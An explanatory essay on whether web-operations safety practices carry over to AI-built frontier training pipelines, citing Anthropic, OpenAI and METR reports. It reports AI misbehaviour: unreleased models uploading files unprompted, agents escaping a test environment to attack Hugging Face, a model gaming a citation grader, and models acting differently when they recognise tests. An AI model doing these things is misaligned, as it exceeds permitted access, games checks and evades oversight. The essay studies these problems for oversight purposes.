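In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added figures that the company plans to update regularly. Anthropic rates its AI research on a scale from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, where AI works without people. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. This means Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised.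 None of the work was fully autonomous. Anthropic drew these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

An outside estimate followed on 5 November, after METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams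 Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models.

Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details would show others how to go faster.

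How much staff productivity speeds up progress is also in dispute. Anthropic had estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that people working about five times as fast would probably be enough. METR's finding makes Anthropic's estimate look too high. By October, employees reported working about 12 times as fast, though METR considers such polls very weak evidence.

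### The case for carrying the methods over

Woods argued that nobody fully understands a complex system, and this was true of hyperscale systems before AI wrote any of their code. Operators kept them running by testing changes, releasing them in stages, watching the results and undoing what failed. If those practices kept the systems safe, it should matter little whether a person or an AI writes a change, as long as it goes through the same steps. Similarly, when people wrote the whole training pipeline, nobody could tell how a model would behave by reading its weights.

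AI may also strengthen the practices. Anthropic ran an automated Claude reviewer over its past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that had got past its engineers and caused incidents on claude.ai, its chat site. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster, and in about two hours it found the debugging setting responsible. Anthropic thinks this would normally have taken two to three days.

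Eric Brandwine of Amazon makes a general version of this argument when he proposes replacing most human approval with automatic controls. OpenAI applies much of the same approach to its models. It built tests from failures it had observed in long-running agents, as operators do when they turn a postmortem into a new test, and reports that models that improved on those tests also behaved more safely in production. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another can prevent or limit the harm. OpenAI does not treat these layers as enough however fast development moves, since it has paused training and held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model when it needed more time.

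### The case against

Kai Chen, who heads alignment research at OpenAI, gave the opposing view in September. Chen said the industry had not solved alignment (making models behave as people intend) and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

Today's AI models occasionally behave in ways their developers did not intend. Anthropic warns that this behaviour could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. An ordinary bug in a web service cannot compound this way, because the service does not write its own replacement.

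Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. METR's formal position is milder. It agrees with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

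Operating without full understanding has worked for web services because they usually meet seven conditions:

| Condition | How a web service meets it |
|---|---|
| Failures show quickly | Most catastrophic faults at Azure appeared within an hour of a release |
| Changes can be reversed | Engineers turn off a flag or reinstall the old version |
| The blast radius is small | The first stage of a release can be 0.1% of traffic |
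| Trials are many | Meta releases its frontend code every three hours |
| The measure of success is independent of the builder | Users' requests succeed or fail, whoever wrote the code |
| The thing tested does not react to the test | A canary runs the same code as any other instance |
| Someone understands each part | A team owns each service |

Web services do not always meet these conditions. Google's faulty quota code showed no sign of trouble for two weeks, and undoing the trigger does not end a metastable failure. Training pipelines meet some of the conditions about as well as web services do, and others much less well.

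### Detecting and reversing faults

A broken web service usually returns errors, but a degraded model still returns fluent text. In September 2025, Anthropic published a postmortem of three faults that had degraded Claude's answers. From 5 August, the first sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third came from a hidden compiler bug.

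A service that returned errors for 16% of requests would set off an alarm within minutes. Anthropic's tests missed the decline in Claude's responses, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could examine. Users' complaints were an important signal, and Anthropic began to correct the routing fault on 4 September, a month after it appeared. Rollback worked once engineers knew what to undo. These faults were in the software that runs finished models, and Anthropic did not blame AI-written code. During training there are no customers to complain, so a similar decline could last longer.

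Training can also go wrong through silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error. Thousands of chips each calculate an adjustment to the weights, and the software combines their results, so one chip's mistake reaches every copy of the model. In its 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models, Google expected such faults to affect training every week or two. In its 2024 paper on Llama 3, Meta attributed six of 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips to silent data corruption, counting only the cases its engineers noticed.

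The size of a faulty chip's error largely determines whether anyone notices it. Suppose software averages the values from 16,000 chips, which should all be the same. If one value is a million times too large, the average is more than 60 times too high, and the model's performance would visibly jump or collapse. If one value is off by 10%, the average moves by less than a thousandth of a percent, which would probably do little harm. Google found faulty hardware by replaying computations exactly and comparing the results, which is close to how engineers use deterministic simulation. The established methods therefore seem to work reasonably well for hardware faults.

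These methods work much less well when the grader rewards the wrong behaviour. Every chip computes the adjustment correctly, the score rises, and the telemetry looks normal. Engineers find out only if someone examines how the model gets its score.

Engineers can easily reverse a change that affects only a model's weights by returning to an earlier checkpoint, though they lose the training since then. They cannot undo what the model did in the meantime. OpenAI has disclosed that unreleased models uploaded files to the internet without being told to, and a rollback does not delete those files. If a model has written code, graded answers or produced data for its successor, that work also remains. To undo it, a company would need a record of everything each model had contributed. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform in August, so the record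 would have to be kept automatically.

### Blast radius and the number of trials

Laboratories can release a finished model in stages, much as Cloudflare releases software. OpenAI first uses a model in isolated research environments, then lets employees use it, and then offers it to the public, with a safety review before each step. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Training and testing had seemed safe because no customers were involved.

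OpenAI has since cut its training clusters off from the internet and put the programs that models run inside virtual machines. Teams of its strongest models continually try to get past these barriers. This is a sensible fault experiment, but it shows only that the barriers hold against OpenAI's existing models, and the model in training may be more capable.

The number of trials is a harder problem. If each trial has a probability p of serious failure, the chance that n trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence after n successes:

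p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 300 releases without a serious failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1%. After 10 training runs without one, the bound is about 26%, so the record is still compatible with a serious failure in about one run in four.

Meta releases its frontend 300 times in less than 38 days. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the three unreleased Anthropic models that METR examined finished training between July and October. At about one a month, 300 training runs would take 25 years. With no other evidence, three successful runs would leave a failure rate as high as 63% plausible.

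The formula also assumes that the trials are alike. One release of a web service differs little from the next, but each large training run is meant to produce a more capable model, often with new methods. Ten good runs are therefore even weaker evidence about the eleventh than the 26% implies.

Laboratories can partly make up for this with smaller runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI paused RL training of its latest models for two weeks in August. It then kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained and evaluated models at a smaller scale to check their behaviour and its safeguards. This is the nearest thing to a canary release in training, and like a canary, it cannot reveal a fault that appears only at a larger scale. If 300 small runs pass, the 1% limit applies only to failures that small runs can produce,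 and a more capable model may fail in ways that a less capable one cannot.

### Measures of success that the builder can influence

Netflix judges an experiment by how many videos users start, and an engineer can't raise that number by writing a more convincing report. In an AI-built pipeline, however, the same family of models may write the training code, the tests, the grader and the review. In Anthropic's June figures, for example, Claude judged whether Claude had succeeded. Separate copies of one model may also fail together, as DynamoDB's three Enactors did.

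People inside the company are not a reliable substitute. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the company framed the questions.

RL makes independence harder still, because it trains the model to get a high score by any route the grader accepts. In October 2025 OpenAI was testing whether a model could cite public data in its answers. The model could not find the information it needed, so it uploaded a file to a temporary hosting service and tried to cite it. A grader that checked only whether the link worked would have rewarded this. OpenAI discovered the trick, which suggests that a lab can catch some cheating if it records what models do as well as their scores.

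### Models that recognise a test

Ordinary software can behave differently in a test because the load or the data differs, but it does not try to work out whether it is being tested, as a language model can. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. Newer models are probably better at it.

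Models also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to stop taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. In their 2025 tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers showed that this awareness reduced covert actions. They could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

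Running more tests does not solve this problem. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. It will break the rule in only about 0.2% of tests, and running more tests will only make that wrong estimate more precise. OpenAI found that better test results led to safer behaviour in production, which is evidence that tests still predict real behaviour to some extent. But that finding applies to failures OpenAI had already seen in real use, which engineers can reproduce realistically.

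### Who understands each part

People can still understand the programs in a training pipeline one at a time, but they have less reason to. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Reading each fix for half an hour would take about ten working weeks, and would teach an engineer much less than spending four years making the fixes. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

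Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. Suppose a change used to take eight hours to write and two to review. If AI writes it in half an hour, review takes 80% of the total time, and skipping it would make the work five times as fast. A company under competitive pressure has a strong incentive to skip review, especially since reviewers who see too many changes stop reading closely.

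No team can own part of the finished model the way a team at Meta owns a service. An engineer can know every program in the pipeline and still be unable to predict how the model will respond to an unfamiliar request. Laboratories therefore depend more on behavioural tests than web companies do, but a model may recognise when it is being tested.

### What the laboratories propose

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats this as a step toward safety cases, which come from safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Error budgets let engineers learn from failures,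 but with a safety case they must argue that the system is safe before it runs. This makes more sense when one failure may do too much harm and there are few trials to learn from.

Many of OpenAI's guidelines have a counterpart in web operations. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they include:

- Review training data with both agents and people, and adjust graders to penalise models that exploit flaws in their test environment.
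- Track how often models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block further progress.
- Keep a model's step-by-step reasoning hidden from automated graders, so that training does not teach it to evade monitoring.
- Store records of what agents did where nobody, including the agents, can change them.
- Monitor runs live, with software that alerts a person on call and pauses the run automatically.

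Write-once records and automatic pauses are well tested and would help with slow detection. The threshold for test recognition addresses a problem that web operators do not have, but it works only if the developer can measure recognition, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI admits that it will be hard to make safety cases as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. The September guidelines covered only RL training, but by November OpenAI was also monitoring all internal use of its frontier models with tools.

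Anthropic's proposals concentrate on measurement. Its software checks every action by agents on its main internal platform before it takes effect. In August the software analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A second system reviews transcripts afterwards. It flags about 100,000 a week, or one or two in every 1,000 according to Business Today, and passes about 50 of the most serious to people. People therefore see roughly one in every one to two million transcripts.

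The number of blocked actions does not show how many harmful ones got through. Anthropic could estimate that by secretly planting known harmful actions and counting how many its software stops, much as Netflix injects faults to test its fallbacks. The estimate would still be too low if real misbehaviour is subtler than the planted kind.

Both companies also propose more scrutiny, though OpenAI keeps more of it in-house. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. In September, OpenAI introduced a framework for publicly reporting misaligned behaviour and used it to disclose six incidents, some of them months old. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to its internal risk staff's. These evaluators could check for themselves whether Anthropic's measures of success are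 sound. METR could do this only in part because it lacked unrestricted access to the company's internal systems and unreleased models.
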